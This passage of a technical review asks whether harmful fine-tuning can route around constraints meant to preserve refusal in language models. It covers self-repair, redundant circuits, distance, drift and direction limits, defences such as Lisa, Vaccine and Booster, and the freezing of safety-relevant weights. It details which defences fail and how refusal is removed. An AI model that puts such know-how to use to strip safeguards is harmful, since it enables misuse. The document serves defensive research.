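λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and at λ = −1 it carries the signal of the opposite statement.

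If a neuron has activation 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, then m = 4. On the true statement Δ = −4, so zero ablation gives λ = 2 × 4/(−4) = −2, which goes well past reversing the signal. On the false statement Δ = 4 and λ = 2, so the same ablation strengthens the signal. With activations of 6 and 5, the dose λ on the true statement would be −11. Setting a neuron to zero therefore applies a dose that varies from prompt to prompt and that the experimenter does not choose.

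Ahmad and colleagues tested one instruction-tuned model each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model they found one or two core neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. They then gave the core a range of doses and measured how much each later unit contributed to the right answer. If a backup switched on only once the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. What they found was close to a straight line:

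E(λ) = own + γλ

Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights because they worked against the core. The other 16 passed the core's signal on. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. In the IOI task on GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same linear relationship, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present before the ablation.

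This is good evidence against an emergency response, but weaker evidence against spare routes, because a real backup can also respond linearly. In the worked example, B has a slope of −2 both as a backup and as a brake. As a backup it has own = 2, so it contributes nothing when A is intact and 2 when A's signal is gone. As a brake it has own = 0. B's contribution at λ = 0 matters more for redundancy than its slope, because it shows what B can supply without A, while the slope describes how B responds to A.

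Another of their results suggests a good deal of redundancy. When they gave Llama's core neuron the signal of the opposite answer, the right answer's lead over the wrong one, summed over both statements, fell from 7.78 to 3.67. The rest of the model, including the counterweights, still outweighed the core neuron's effect in favor of the wrong answer. The same happened in the other three models.

The law may not hold far beyond these experiments. Apart from the IOI test, Ahmad and colleagues used one kind of question, read the answer at one token, and chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, although the two studies measured different things on different text.

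### More than one circuit for a task

An intact model might contain several complete mechanisms for the same task, even if none of its components react to damage. Researchers look for these mechanisms in the form of circuits, which are sets of components and connections that can still perform a task when the experimenter ablates everything else. Each connection, or edge, carries one component's output to a later component. Early studies usually referred to "the" circuit for a task, implying that there was only one.

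Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for other circuits that do the IOI task. The model has about 32,500 edges at the level of detail they used. Keeping the weights fixed, they trained a mask to select a small set of edges that can do the task with all other edges set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. One circuit had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and both gave the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in the two circuits. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%. Twenty IOI circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6% had only 11 edges common to all of them.

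The circuits, however, shared many more components than edges, so they often connected the same parts in different ways. The overlap also depended on what a circuit had to preserve. With another search method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6% when they only had to favour the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Someone who fine-tunes a model usually wants to keep most of its other behaviour, so the larger overlap may be more relevant.

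Nor does a second circuit necessarily work as a spare. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names. Yet 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. The second circuit can do the task when the rest of the model is silent, but it couldn't do so when the rest was running and the first circuit was missing. Either the few shared edges are vital or the remaining ones interfere. (The search favoured circuits whose removal breaks the task, so some of this is by design.)

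Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of just three edges, running from the input through the first MLP layer and one late attention head to the output, that gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so testing edges one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered. Removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. When they deleted all three edges from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52%. A new search that barred all three found no circuit that scored above 80% on the full task, though good alternatives existed for each of its two sentence patterns separately. A model can therefore have many circuits for a task but few ways round particular connections, which is encouraging for a defender who can choose where to put a constraint.

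Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why low-overlap circuits exist. It assumes that each edge adds its contribution to the stream without normalisation, and that edges' effects on the scores add up almost linearly. It also assumes that the model's chosen token leads the runner-up by some minimum margin, and that pruning a circuit out of the model shifts every score by less than half that margin. Under these conditions, two sets of edges with nearly the same summed effect on every prompt give the same answers. If there are far more possible sets than distinguishable outcomes, some sets with little overlap must match.

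The experiments are much stronger evidence than the theorem, which relies heavily on its assumption about margins. That assumption already requires the pruned circuits to stay close to the full model. The proof also needs more possible sets of edges than distinguishable outcomes. At the coarse level the proof uses, GPT-2 Small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges, and so at most 2¹⁵⁶ sets of them, while the proof's count of outcomes at least doubles with every score that has to match. The guarantee therefore fails by the time 156 scores have to match, which takes only 78 prompts with two names each.

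### Different circuits, same mechanism

Circuits that look different may still work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the task they used, a sequence of random tokens begins to repeat, and the model has to copy the token that came next the first time. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. In the largest model, circuits for tokens of different frequency shared 37% of their combined edges on average, while circuits from repeated searches at the same frequency shared 39%, so most of the variation came from the search itself.

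The differences hardly affected what the circuits could do. Edges that appeared at only one frequency level raised accuracy at the other levels by 81% to 97% as much as at their own. A circuit with only the edges found in all five test conditions lacked some accuracy, but adding the edges found in three or four conditions recovered at least 99% of it in every model except the smallest. Bayat Makou and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at the last token of one prompt with that from another. In every model except the smallest, the output followed the transplanted state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency level.

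To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The circuits could vary because the search is unstable, because several descriptions fit one mechanism equally well, or because the model really does contain duplicates. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, only deliberately ablating several circuits could provide specific evidence of duplication. Their own deletions are evidence against it for this task. Removing a single circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases, and a model with a complete backup circuit should have done better. For a defender, this would mean that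 blocking the edges in one published circuit diagram may achieve little, but blocking the mechanism the diagrams share could still work.

### Several ways to change an answer

An attacker wants to change a behaviour, so the number of separate ways to do that also matters. Yavuz tested this with two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba and the right answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activations they had on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the intermediate answer score higher than the right one in 10 of 11 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Random neurons never had this effect.

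A group of twelve neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too.

Such alternatives were more common when the right answer had a narrower lead. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where it led by less than 4 units, but in only 4 of 13 where it led by more. The sample is small, and Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results. The pattern is still plausible, since many different changes can reverse a narrow lead. Yavuz tested only factual questions, but if refusal works similarly, requests that a model only narrowly refuses would be the easiest to turn into compliance by several separate routes.

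### Fixed weights and training

Self-repair takes place within a single run of the model, with the weights fixed, so it can use only mechanisms that earlier training produced. Harmful fine-tuning changes the weights, but it has to do so by following the gradient. Chen and colleagues' search isolates an IOI circuit by switching off about 96% of the model's connections, which fine-tuning doesn't do. The existence of that circuit therefore doesn't show that gradient descent would strengthen it enough to take over.

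Ablation and pruning also remove a component's contribution, whereas freezing leaves it in place, so a backup has nothing to replace. If the frozen layers add 3 units to the score for refusing, they can keep adding them throughout fine-tuning, and the trainable layers have to outweigh them or change the frozen layers' input. Self-repair could even help the defender, because a refusal with several backups is harder to destroy by damaging one component.

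Researchers have to freeze part of a model and train the rest to find out whether fine-tuning works around the frozen part. Neither ablation nor measurements of intrinsic dimension involve doing this.

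## View one: spare parameters let training go round a local constraint

Lu and colleagues make the fullest case that local constraints fail because of redundancy. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A large language model has far more weights than any one behaviour needs, so a great many settings of those weights produce harmful answers.
2. A defence that limits distance, direction or activation drift rules out only some of those settings.
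3. The harmful settings lie throughout the space of possible weights, so many of them satisfy whatever limit the defender has chosen.
4. Fine-tuning on harmful examples keeps lowering the loss on them, and with enough steps it reaches one of the permitted harmful settings.
5. The model can therefore give harmful answers while every quantity the defender limits stays within bounds.

Lu and colleagues call this outcome an illusion of safety. They propose constraining the final hidden state, which every output depends on.

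The work on intrinsic dimension supports the claim that models have plenty of spare weights. The dispute is over whether harmful settings lie everywhere (step 3) and whether training reaches them with a limit in place (step 4). The amount of training also matters. Lu and colleagues accept that existing defences help at first, but when they trained defended models for 50 epochs (passes through the dataset), the Harmful Score rose above 30 within the first ten.

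### A model with many equal paths

A very simple model shows why spare weights could cause trouble. Suppose a language model refuses a request when its refusal score R is positive, and R is the sum of n path weights:

R = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The score starts at 1 and training has to bring it to −1, so the sum must fall by 2. If the defender leaves m weights free, the shortest update lowers each of them by 2/m. The length of that update is

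√(m × (2/m)²) = 2/√m

Gradient descent lowers every free weight by the same amount at each step, so it follows exactly this route. With a fixed step size, the number of steps is proportional to 1/m. For n = 1,000:

| Paths frozen | Paths free | Shortest update | Length compared with no freeze | Steps compared with no freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.063 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.089 | 1.41 | 2 |
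| 990 | 10 | 0.632 | 10 | 100 |
| 999 | 1 | 2 | 31.6 | 1,000 |

Freezing half the model barely hinders fine-tuning. The update is 41% longer and takes twice as many steps, but anyone who can train for another hour can still complete it. Even with 99% of the paths frozen, training still succeeds, though it takes a hundred times as long.

A small distance limit may not help either. To stop the harmful change with nothing frozen, the defender must keep the weights within 0.063 of where they started. If a customer's task requires moving one particular weight by 0.5, any limit that allows the task also allows the harmful change. The problem gets worse with more paths: with a million, the harmful update is only 0.002 long. Drift is also hard to spot, because with 1,000 free paths each path's contribution changes by only 0.002, which a defender checking the paths one at a time could easily miss.

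Combining the two limits works better. With 990 paths frozen and a distance limit of 0.5, training can't lower the score by 2, but a customer whose task needs one of the ten free weights can still move that weight by 0.5.

The model doesn't support the argument against projection. If, in every update, the defender subtracts the average change across all the weights from each weight's change, the sum can't change, however many paths there are. Deleting one direction out of 1,000 is enough if it's the right one. In a real network, the effect of a weight depends on the other weights, so the right direction can shift during training and may differ between harmful requests. The argument against projection depends on those complications rather than on the number of paths.

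The paths may also be unequal. If path i contributes gᵢwᵢ, the shortest update has length 2/√(Σgᵢ²), where the sum is over the free paths. If ten paths have g = 30 and the other 990 have g = 1, freezing only those ten makes the update 3.2 times longer. That is a bigger effect than freezing half of the equal paths, and this is when protecting a few weights would be worthwhile.

### Limits on distance

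Lu and colleagues tested a distance limit on Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the model on 500 harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers, and added a penalty on the Euclidean distance from the aligned weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance fell slightly from 0.90 to 0.88, while the Harmful Score rose from 8 to 73. For comparison, they trained the model without the penalty to label 500 film-review snippets from SST-2 as positive or negative, which moved the weights by more than 2.

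The harmful model therefore ended up closer to the original than the harmless one did. This is the most important result of the test, because any distance limit loose enough to allow the film-review model would also allow the harmful one. The film-review training didn't reward staying close to the original, though, so a closer model might have done the task equally well. The two harmful checkpoints were almost equally far from the aligned model, but only one was nearly safe, so distance alone is a poor measure of safety.

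The test is much weaker evidence against a strict limit. The constraint was a soft penalty with a strength of 0.01, although Lu and colleagues describe it as strict. At a distance of 0.9, the penalty adds less than 0.01 to the loss, whereas doubling the probability that the model gives to every word of the harmful answers lowers the loss by 0.69. Training could therefore reduce the total loss even as the distance grew. The distance settled near 0.9, but nobody had set that as a maximum. A firm limit of, say, 0.3 might have kept the model safe.

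Building a firm limit isn't difficult. After each step, the training program measures how far a weight matrix has moved and, if the distance exceeds the allowed radius γ, pulls the matrix back to the boundary:

W ← W₀ + γ(W − W₀)/‖W − W₀‖

*Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (2020) compared this method with penalties on image classifiers. Under the firm limit, many weight matrices ended training right at the boundary, while the penalty didn't keep them within any comparable boundary. The firm limit also gave higher accuracy on most of the new tasks, so it doesn't necessarily harm a customer's results more than a penalty does.

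There is even a guarantee for firm limits. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, proved that if fine-tuning keeps the weights within a radius ε of the aligned model θ₀, then

G(θ) ≤ G(θ₀) + Lε

G, the safety gap, is how much worse the model predicts safe answers than the best possible predictor would. L, the local sensitivity, is the most that the loss on those answers can change per unit of distance inside the radius. The guarantee holds however redundant the model is, but redundancy can make L large. In the model with 1,000 equal paths, moving one unit in the worst direction changes the refusal score by √1,000, or about 32, which is why the radius has to be so small.

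A radius that small may leave too little room to learn the customer's task. In experiments on Llama-2-7B, the same researchers found that a stronger distance penalty preserved earlier training but held back learning of the new task more than mixing in some of the earlier kind of data did. However, they used a general instruction dataset as a stand-in for safety training, so they measured general forgetting rather than loss of refusal.

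### Limits on activation drift

Lu and colleagues trained a model on harmful examples with a penalty on activation drift, which is how far the model's internal activations moved from those of the aligned model, averaged over the layers. The drift was about 35 at both step 120 and step 480, while the Harmful Score rose from 12 to 59. Harmless training without a penalty produced more drift, so total drift didn't separate the harmful model from the harmless one.

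This penalty was soft too, and it seems to have been too weak. It covered all the layers, which should include the last one. The model chooses each word from its final hidden state, so it can't switch from refusing to complying unless that state changes. The state evidently did change despite the penalty, so this experiment doesn't show how training would get round a limit that kept the state fixed. An average over layers can also hide a large change in one of them.

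Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical version of the argument. They write a layer's output as y = f(Wh), where h is its input and f is a simple nonlinear function. For small changes in the weights and the input,

Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔWh₀)

A layer's output can change because its input changes (Δh) or because its weights change (ΔW). Peng and colleagues conclude that limiting only one of these is not enough. If the defender restricts the weights, the model can still produce harmful outputs through other activation pathways, which they call rerouting. If the defender restricts activations on a sample of harmful prompts, the weights can still produce large changes on prompts outside the sample.

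The two sources of change are less independent than they appear in the formula. For a given prompt, the input to a layer can change only if the weights of earlier layers have changed, so a tight enough limit on every layer also keeps Δh small. Rerouting past a weight limit therefore needs either layers that the limit leaves out or small changes that build up across layers. A change that grows by 10% at each layer is 21 times larger after 32 layers. Activation limits do have a gap, but it comes from the choice of sample prompts, and a model with no spare weights could have the same problem.

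Single limits also did better in Peng and colleagues' experiments than their theory suggests. Their method combines two limits. It projects weight updates so that outputs on sample harmful prompts stay nearly the same, and it penalises changes in features linked to refusal. They find those features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. On four models, each limit alone gave lower Harmful Scores than most rival defences, and the combination did best. One kind of limit can evidently help a lot even if fine-tuning can still get round it in some ways.

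Even the combined method protected less well against stronger attacks. On Llama-2-7B, with SST-2 as the customer's task, its Harmful Score was 10.5 when 5% of the training data was harmful and 30.8 when half of it was, compared with 72.7 and 82.0 without a defense. When Peng and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the combined method's score rose from 35 to 68. This is roughly what the many-path model predicts, because extra limits make the harmful change harder to produce but a stronger attack can still produce it.

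### Limits on direction

The most striking of Lu and colleagues' tests concerns direction. If only a few directions in weight space lead to harmful behaviour, a defender can try to block them. To find out how common such directions are, Lu and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of one, so that the change to each matrix is

ΔW = BAᵀ

where A and B are vectors. They drew A at random and kept it fixed, which left training free to adjust only B. In ordinary LoRA training can adjust both vectors, and so can turn towards an easier direction. They repeated the experiment with eight different random choices of A. The Harmful Score passed 65 every time. The cosine similarity between any two of the resulting updates was below 0.01 in size, which means that they were almost perpendicular. Lu and colleagues conclude that harmful directions are everywhere, so blocking a limited number of them is futile.

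They support this with two propositions. One establishes that updates built from independent random vectors A are nearly perpendicular in a large model. The other establishes that a random A almost never leaves training stuck at the start. By the chain rule, the gradient for B is

∇_B L = (∇_W L)A

where L is now the loss on harmful examples. This is zero only if A falls in the null space of ∇_W L, the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero. As long as ∇_W L itself isn't zero, a random vector has no chance of landing there. Lu and colleagues extend the point to defences that delete some directions from the gradient: if the defence deletes far fewer directions than the matrix has, a random A should still have something left to work with. (This needs the remaining gradient to be non-zero, so it fails if the deleted directions happen to contain all of it.)

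A non-zero gradient guarantees only that training can begin to lower the loss. For example, suppose two weights u and v both start at zero, and the loss is (u − 1)² + (v − 1)². If a defender freezes v, the gradient for u is −2, so training can start. But it stops at u = 1, because the loss can't fall below 1 while v is frozen. The proposition applies to this example as well as to a language model, so it establishes little about where training ends up.

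In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) directly measured how often training reaches a target loss. They trained small image networks in random slices of weight space, as in the intrinsic-dimension experiments. For a given target loss, the share of runs that succeeded jumped sharply from almost none to almost all at a certain number of dimensions. Lower targets required more dimensions, and starting closer to the target required fewer. They compare this to looking for the moon in a random direction in the night sky, which is more likely to work the closer the moon is.

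An aligned chat model may start very close, since only its tendency to refuse has to change. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their proposition doesn't guarantee convergence, and they rely on the eight runs to show that it happens. The runs are fairly good evidence. All eight succeeded, which implies, with 95% confidence, that at least 69% of random choices of A would succeed in the same setting.

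However, the restriction on training was milder than "rank one" suggests. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, B contains 4,096 trainable numbers, so training can make the layer add any vector to its output. A only determines how strongly that vector appears for each input. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, found that fixing A at random and training B works nearly as well as training both, while fixing B and training A works considerably worse. *IPA* (2025) reports the same pattern for A and describes A as little more than a random projector of the input. A harder test of Lu and colleagues' claim would fix B at random, which would restrict what the update can add to the output.

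The near-zero cosines are even less informative. For two rank-one updates, the cosine splits into a product:

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = cos(B₁, B₂) × cos(A₁, A₂)

Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, and combining many matrices lowers the overall figure further. Lu and colleagues chose the A vectors at random and never changed them, so the updates would have been almost perpendicular even if training had found the same B in all eight runs.

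Identical B vectors would mean that the runs had all found the same route. Suppose that, at some layer, every harmful prompt produces roughly the same input vector μ, and that adding a vector v to the layer's output makes the model comply. One run has A₁·μ = 2, so training learns B₁ = v/2. Another has A₂·μ = −0.5, so training learns B₂ = −2v. Both updates add v when the prompt is harmful:

B₁(A₁·μ) = (v/2) × 2 = v
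B₂(A₂·μ) = (−2v) × (−0.5) = v

The two updates are nearly perpendicular as vectors of weights, yet they have the same effect on the model. A defender who prevented the layer from adding v would stop both. The projection ΔW′ = PΔW turns each update into (PB)Aᵀ, so if P removes v, both updates become zero, whatever A is.

There is some evidence that this happens. Zhu and colleagues proved that when a layer's inputs span no more dimensions than the rank of the update, almost any fixed A can reproduce a trained LoRA update exactly, given the right B. Real inputs span more dimensions than one, so with a rank of one the match could only be approximate. They also trained RoBERTa-Large on the same task from five different random starting points and got similar B matrices, whereas training on different tasks produced different ones. Gröger and colleagues' finding that a constant vector per layer can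 replace most of a LoRA update is also consistent with this.

The only evidence here from harmful fine-tuning is more tentative. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each fine-tuned separately on harmful data. Of the five attention heads that contributed most to misaligned answers, three were in the same locations in all three versions. However, heads in the same location may still do different things, and the study covered only three fine-tunes of one small model.

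Lu and colleagues could test whether their eight runs used the same route by comparing the B vectors, or by comparing what the updates add to the residual stream on the same prompts. A more demanding test would block whatever the first run learned to add, train again, and repeat until training fails. If harmful routes are as plentiful as they argue, this should take a very large number of rounds.

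Even if harmful fine-tuning had only one route around a constraint, blocking it might also impair a customer's legitimate fine-tuning. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for a set of directions in weight space that matter for safety and not for other learning, and found none. The main directions of harmful updates overlapped strongly with those of helpful ones. If this is generally true, removing the harmful directions also removes much of what ordinary fine-tuning needs. This is a serious objection to projection defences, but it differs from the redundancy objection because it rests on harmful and useful changes sharing directions, rather than on harmful changes having many possible directions.

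### Lisa, Vaccine and Booster

Lu and colleagues also tested three published defences, treating each as an example of one kind of constraint. They mixed 10% harmful examples into four ordinary training sets and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each for 20 epochs. The scores below are averages over the four training sets.

| Defence | Treated as a limit on | When it acts | Harmful Score | Task accuracy |
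|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Lisa | Distance | During fine-tuning | 52.5 | 73.5 |
| Vaccine | Activation drift | Before fine-tuning | 62.5 | 73.3 |
| Booster | Direction | Before fine-tuning | 62.3 | 73.7 |

With each of the three defences, the model still answered most harmful requests harmfully, and accuracy fell by between four and five points. Whatever the cause, this counts against a provider relying on them. The results are harder to use as evidence about redundancy, because none of the three defences closely matches the constraint it is supposed to represent.

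*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) classes Vaccine and Booster as methods that strengthen a model before fine-tuning. Booster, for example, simulates a harmful training step and penalises the model according to how much that step improves its harmful answers. Neither method restricts the user's fine-tuning, so every weight can move in any direction and by any amount. Training has no constraint to go round, and could undo these defences even in a model with few spare weights.

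Lisa does act during fine-tuning, but its penalty is looser than a limit on distance from the aligned model. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, describe a method that alternates between two phases, some steps on the provider's safety data and then some on the user's data. In each phase, the penalty discourages movement away from the point where the previous phase ended:

user phase: minimise h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃‖²

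Here h is the loss on the user's data, w̃ is the model at the end of the last safety phase, and ρ sets the penalty's strength. The reference point moves with every switch, so if each phase shifts the weights by 0.1, ten rounds of two phases could in principle move them 2 units from the aligned model. The safety phases are supposed to prevent harmful drift, and they provide much of the benefit. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, adding the penalty lowered the Harmful Score by at most 6.5 points compared with alternating alone.

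How well Lisa does also depends a great deal on the model. As Lu and colleagues raised the harmful share of the SST-2 training data from 5% to 30%, Lisa's score on Qwen2.5-7B went from 26 to 45, against 67 to 71 with no defence. On Gemma-1.1-7B it stayed between 52 and 61, not far below the undefended model for most mixtures. Peng and colleagues found similar variation, with Lisa lowering the average score from 52 to 28 on Llama-2-7B but only from 64 to 49 on Mistral-7B. All of these models have billions of spare weights, so redundancy alone doesn't explain why the same defence works so much better on some than on others. (Lu and colleagues' Qwen results for Vaccine are unreliable: three of the four scores are identical to those for Llama, and the average doesn't match the row, which suggests a copying error.)

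Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *A Few Steps Further* that such defences wear off. They tested six defences, including Vaccine and Booster, on four open models, training each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at three learning rates. An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request. This harmfulness score rose in all 72 runs, by 0.37 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

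The exception was a defence called VAA, which trains a model to stay aligned when its weights are disturbed. On Zephyr-7B it kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But the defended model was much less capable from the start, scoring 0.43 on general tests against 0.66 for the undefended version. VAA also succeeded on only one of four models, and Zloczower and colleagues don't know whether it would still work there after longer training.

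They explain the failures without appealing to spare weights. Each defence prepares the model for a limited attack, such as a disturbance of a certain size or a short simulated fine-tune, and nothing enforces the protection afterwards. Longer training takes the model beyond what the defence prepared it for. That explanation fits Vaccine and Booster at least as well as redundancy does. It applies less well to methods that stay active during training, which also have trouble. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) made half of the fine-tuning data harmful and found that most penalty-based defences let harmful answers rise well above the aligned model's level.

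### How much of the argument stands

The evidence supports a narrower argument than Lu and colleagues' own. A harmful model can be closer to the aligned model than a harmless one is, in both its weights and its activations. A provider therefore can't use the amount of change to tell whether fine-tuning is safe, and a mild penalty on that amount won't keep it safe. Training can also remove refusal through more than one set of weight changes, since eight randomly chosen sets all worked. A defence that looks only for the exact weight changes seen in an earlier attack will probably miss the next attack.

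The larger claim, that training will find a way round any local constraint, requires harmful routes that function independently, not just routes that use different weights. None of these experiments establishes that such routes exist. If many different weight changes all act through one mechanism, redundancy lets training get round a defence that freezes some of the weights, but not one that blocks the mechanism. The stress tests also didn't impose any limit that training couldn't break, whereas freezing does, because frozen weights can't change. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tests protection of the supposed safety layers by repeating the harmful fine-tuning with that protection in place.

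## View two: safe behaviour depends on few parameters, which can be protected

A model's current refusal behaviour seems to depend on a small share of its weights. On the second view, fine-tuning weakens refusal mainly by changing those weights, so a provider can freeze them and let the customer train the rest. People who hold this view can accept that countless other weight settings may produce harmful answers, as long as ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reach them.

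### Scoring the weights

To find the weights that refusal depends on, Wei and colleagues used a score from pruning research known as SNIP:

I(W) = average of |W × ∂L/∂W|

L is the model's loss on a prompt with a given answer, and the average is over many such examples. The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Deleting a weight changes it by −W, so the product of the weight and the gradient estimates how much the loss would change. Taking the absolute value before averaging prevents a weight that helps on some examples and hurts on others from scoring zero.

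They calculated the score twice for every weight, once on safety data and once on general data. The safety data were 420 harmful instructions, each with a refusal written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. The general data were everyday instructions from Alpaca, with the safety-related ones removed. They then took the weights that ranked near the top on the safety data and removed any that also ranked near the top on the general data. This set difference is meant to leave weights that matter for refusal and little else.

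Take four invented weights, and count the top two on each kind of data as important:

| Weight | Value | Gradient, safety data | Safety score | Gradient, general data | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| D | 0.01 | 8 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.05 |

A and B rank highest on the safety data, and C and A on the general data, so the set difference contains only B. Deleting A would impair refusal more than deleting B, but it would also damage the model's general ability to write, which it needs to write refusals.

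The safety score can mislead anyone who wants to freeze weights instead of deleting them. Weight D has the lowest score because it is already close to zero, so deleting it changes almost nothing. But moving it by 0.1 would change the loss on refusals by about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for B. Fine-tuning moves weights, so a defender should probably rank them by gradient alone. The set difference is also less useful to a defender. A customer's training is likely to move A, because general text depends on it, and this may weaken refusal.

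### How small the safety-relevant part is

When Wei and colleagues deleted under 3% of the weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, chosen by set difference, the model refused almost none of 100 held-out harmful instructions. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. That loss is bigger than it sounds, because guessing would score about 37.5% (three of the tests offer two options and three offer four). When they deleted the top safety scorers without taking the set difference, accuracy fell to about 35%, which is no better than guessing.

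Their second method gives cleaner evidence. From each weight matrix, it removes directions that matter for refusals and are perpendicular to those that matter for general instructions. In one such test, the model failed to refuse 71% of plain harmful requests while its accuracy stayed at 58%. The results come only from Llama-2's chat models, and "few" parameters can still mean about 200 million, which is 3% of seven billion.

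Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, found that safety depends on an even smaller part of the model. They define a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix, and count it as a safety neuron if switching it off shifts the model's internal representation beyond a threshold on every harmful query in their set. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, switching off the safety neurons, about 0.5% of the total, raised the average attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get past refusal) from 4% to 87%. Average accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K fell from 36.5% to 34.8%. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised the attack success rate only to 6%. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B gave similar results.

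In these experiments, refusal persisted after the loss of the first few safety neurons, then broke down suddenly once around 0.3% of neurons were lost in Llama-2-7B-Chat. One would expect that pattern if safety neurons were partly redundant.

Researchers agree better on the size of the safety-relevant part than on where it is:

| Source | What they count | Estimated share | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
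| Wei and colleagues | Single weights | About 3% | Easiest to separate from general ability in MLP layers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rows and columns | Under 1% | Mostly attention, in the early layers |
| Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* | Whole layers | 5 to 9 consecutive layers | Middle layers |

The studies disagree partly because their methods can detect different things. Their findings on layer depth are closer than the table suggests. *Panacea* (2025), which proposes a repair for models after harmful fine-tuning, compares several such studies of Llama-2-7B and finds that most of them place the safety-related parameters in the early and middle layers.

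A harder problem for the view is overlap. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) also found that safety neurons are few and that repeated trials pick out much the same ones, but many of them matter for helpfulness as well. Freezing the shared neurons may get in the way of a customer's task, and leaving them free exposes refusal to whatever that task does to them. (The models in that work learnt refusal through a restricted form of training called (IA)³, so the overlap could differ in models that went through full fine-tuning.)

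### Freezing the located part

Li and Kim's Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis would explain why so few components might be enough. It holds that safety training teaches a model only a yes-or-no choice between fulfilling a request and refusing it. Li and Kim sort a model's units into four groups: those that matter for safety, for general ability, or for both, and those that are redundant.

With about 7.5% of its components frozen, the model kept its safe behaviour while it adapted to new tasks. The test did not include an attacker who knew which components were frozen and chose data to get round them.

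Li and Kim also use redundancy to defend models. About 20% of the units in a pretrained model are spare, and safety training that changes only those units can teach refusal with little loss of general ability. But this result supports the first view as much as the second. If spare units can learn to refuse while the rest of the model stays fixed, they can presumably learn to comply in the same way.

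SPPFT freezes a band of middle layers instead. To find the band, Li, Yao and colleagues gave the model pairs of prompts and compared the internal vectors at the last token, layer by layer. In the first layers, the vectors for a harmless prompt and a malicious one are about as similar as those for two harmless prompts. Somewhere in the middle layers, the harmless and malicious vectors start to diverge. The pretrained versions of the same models don't show this gap, which suggests that safety training created it.

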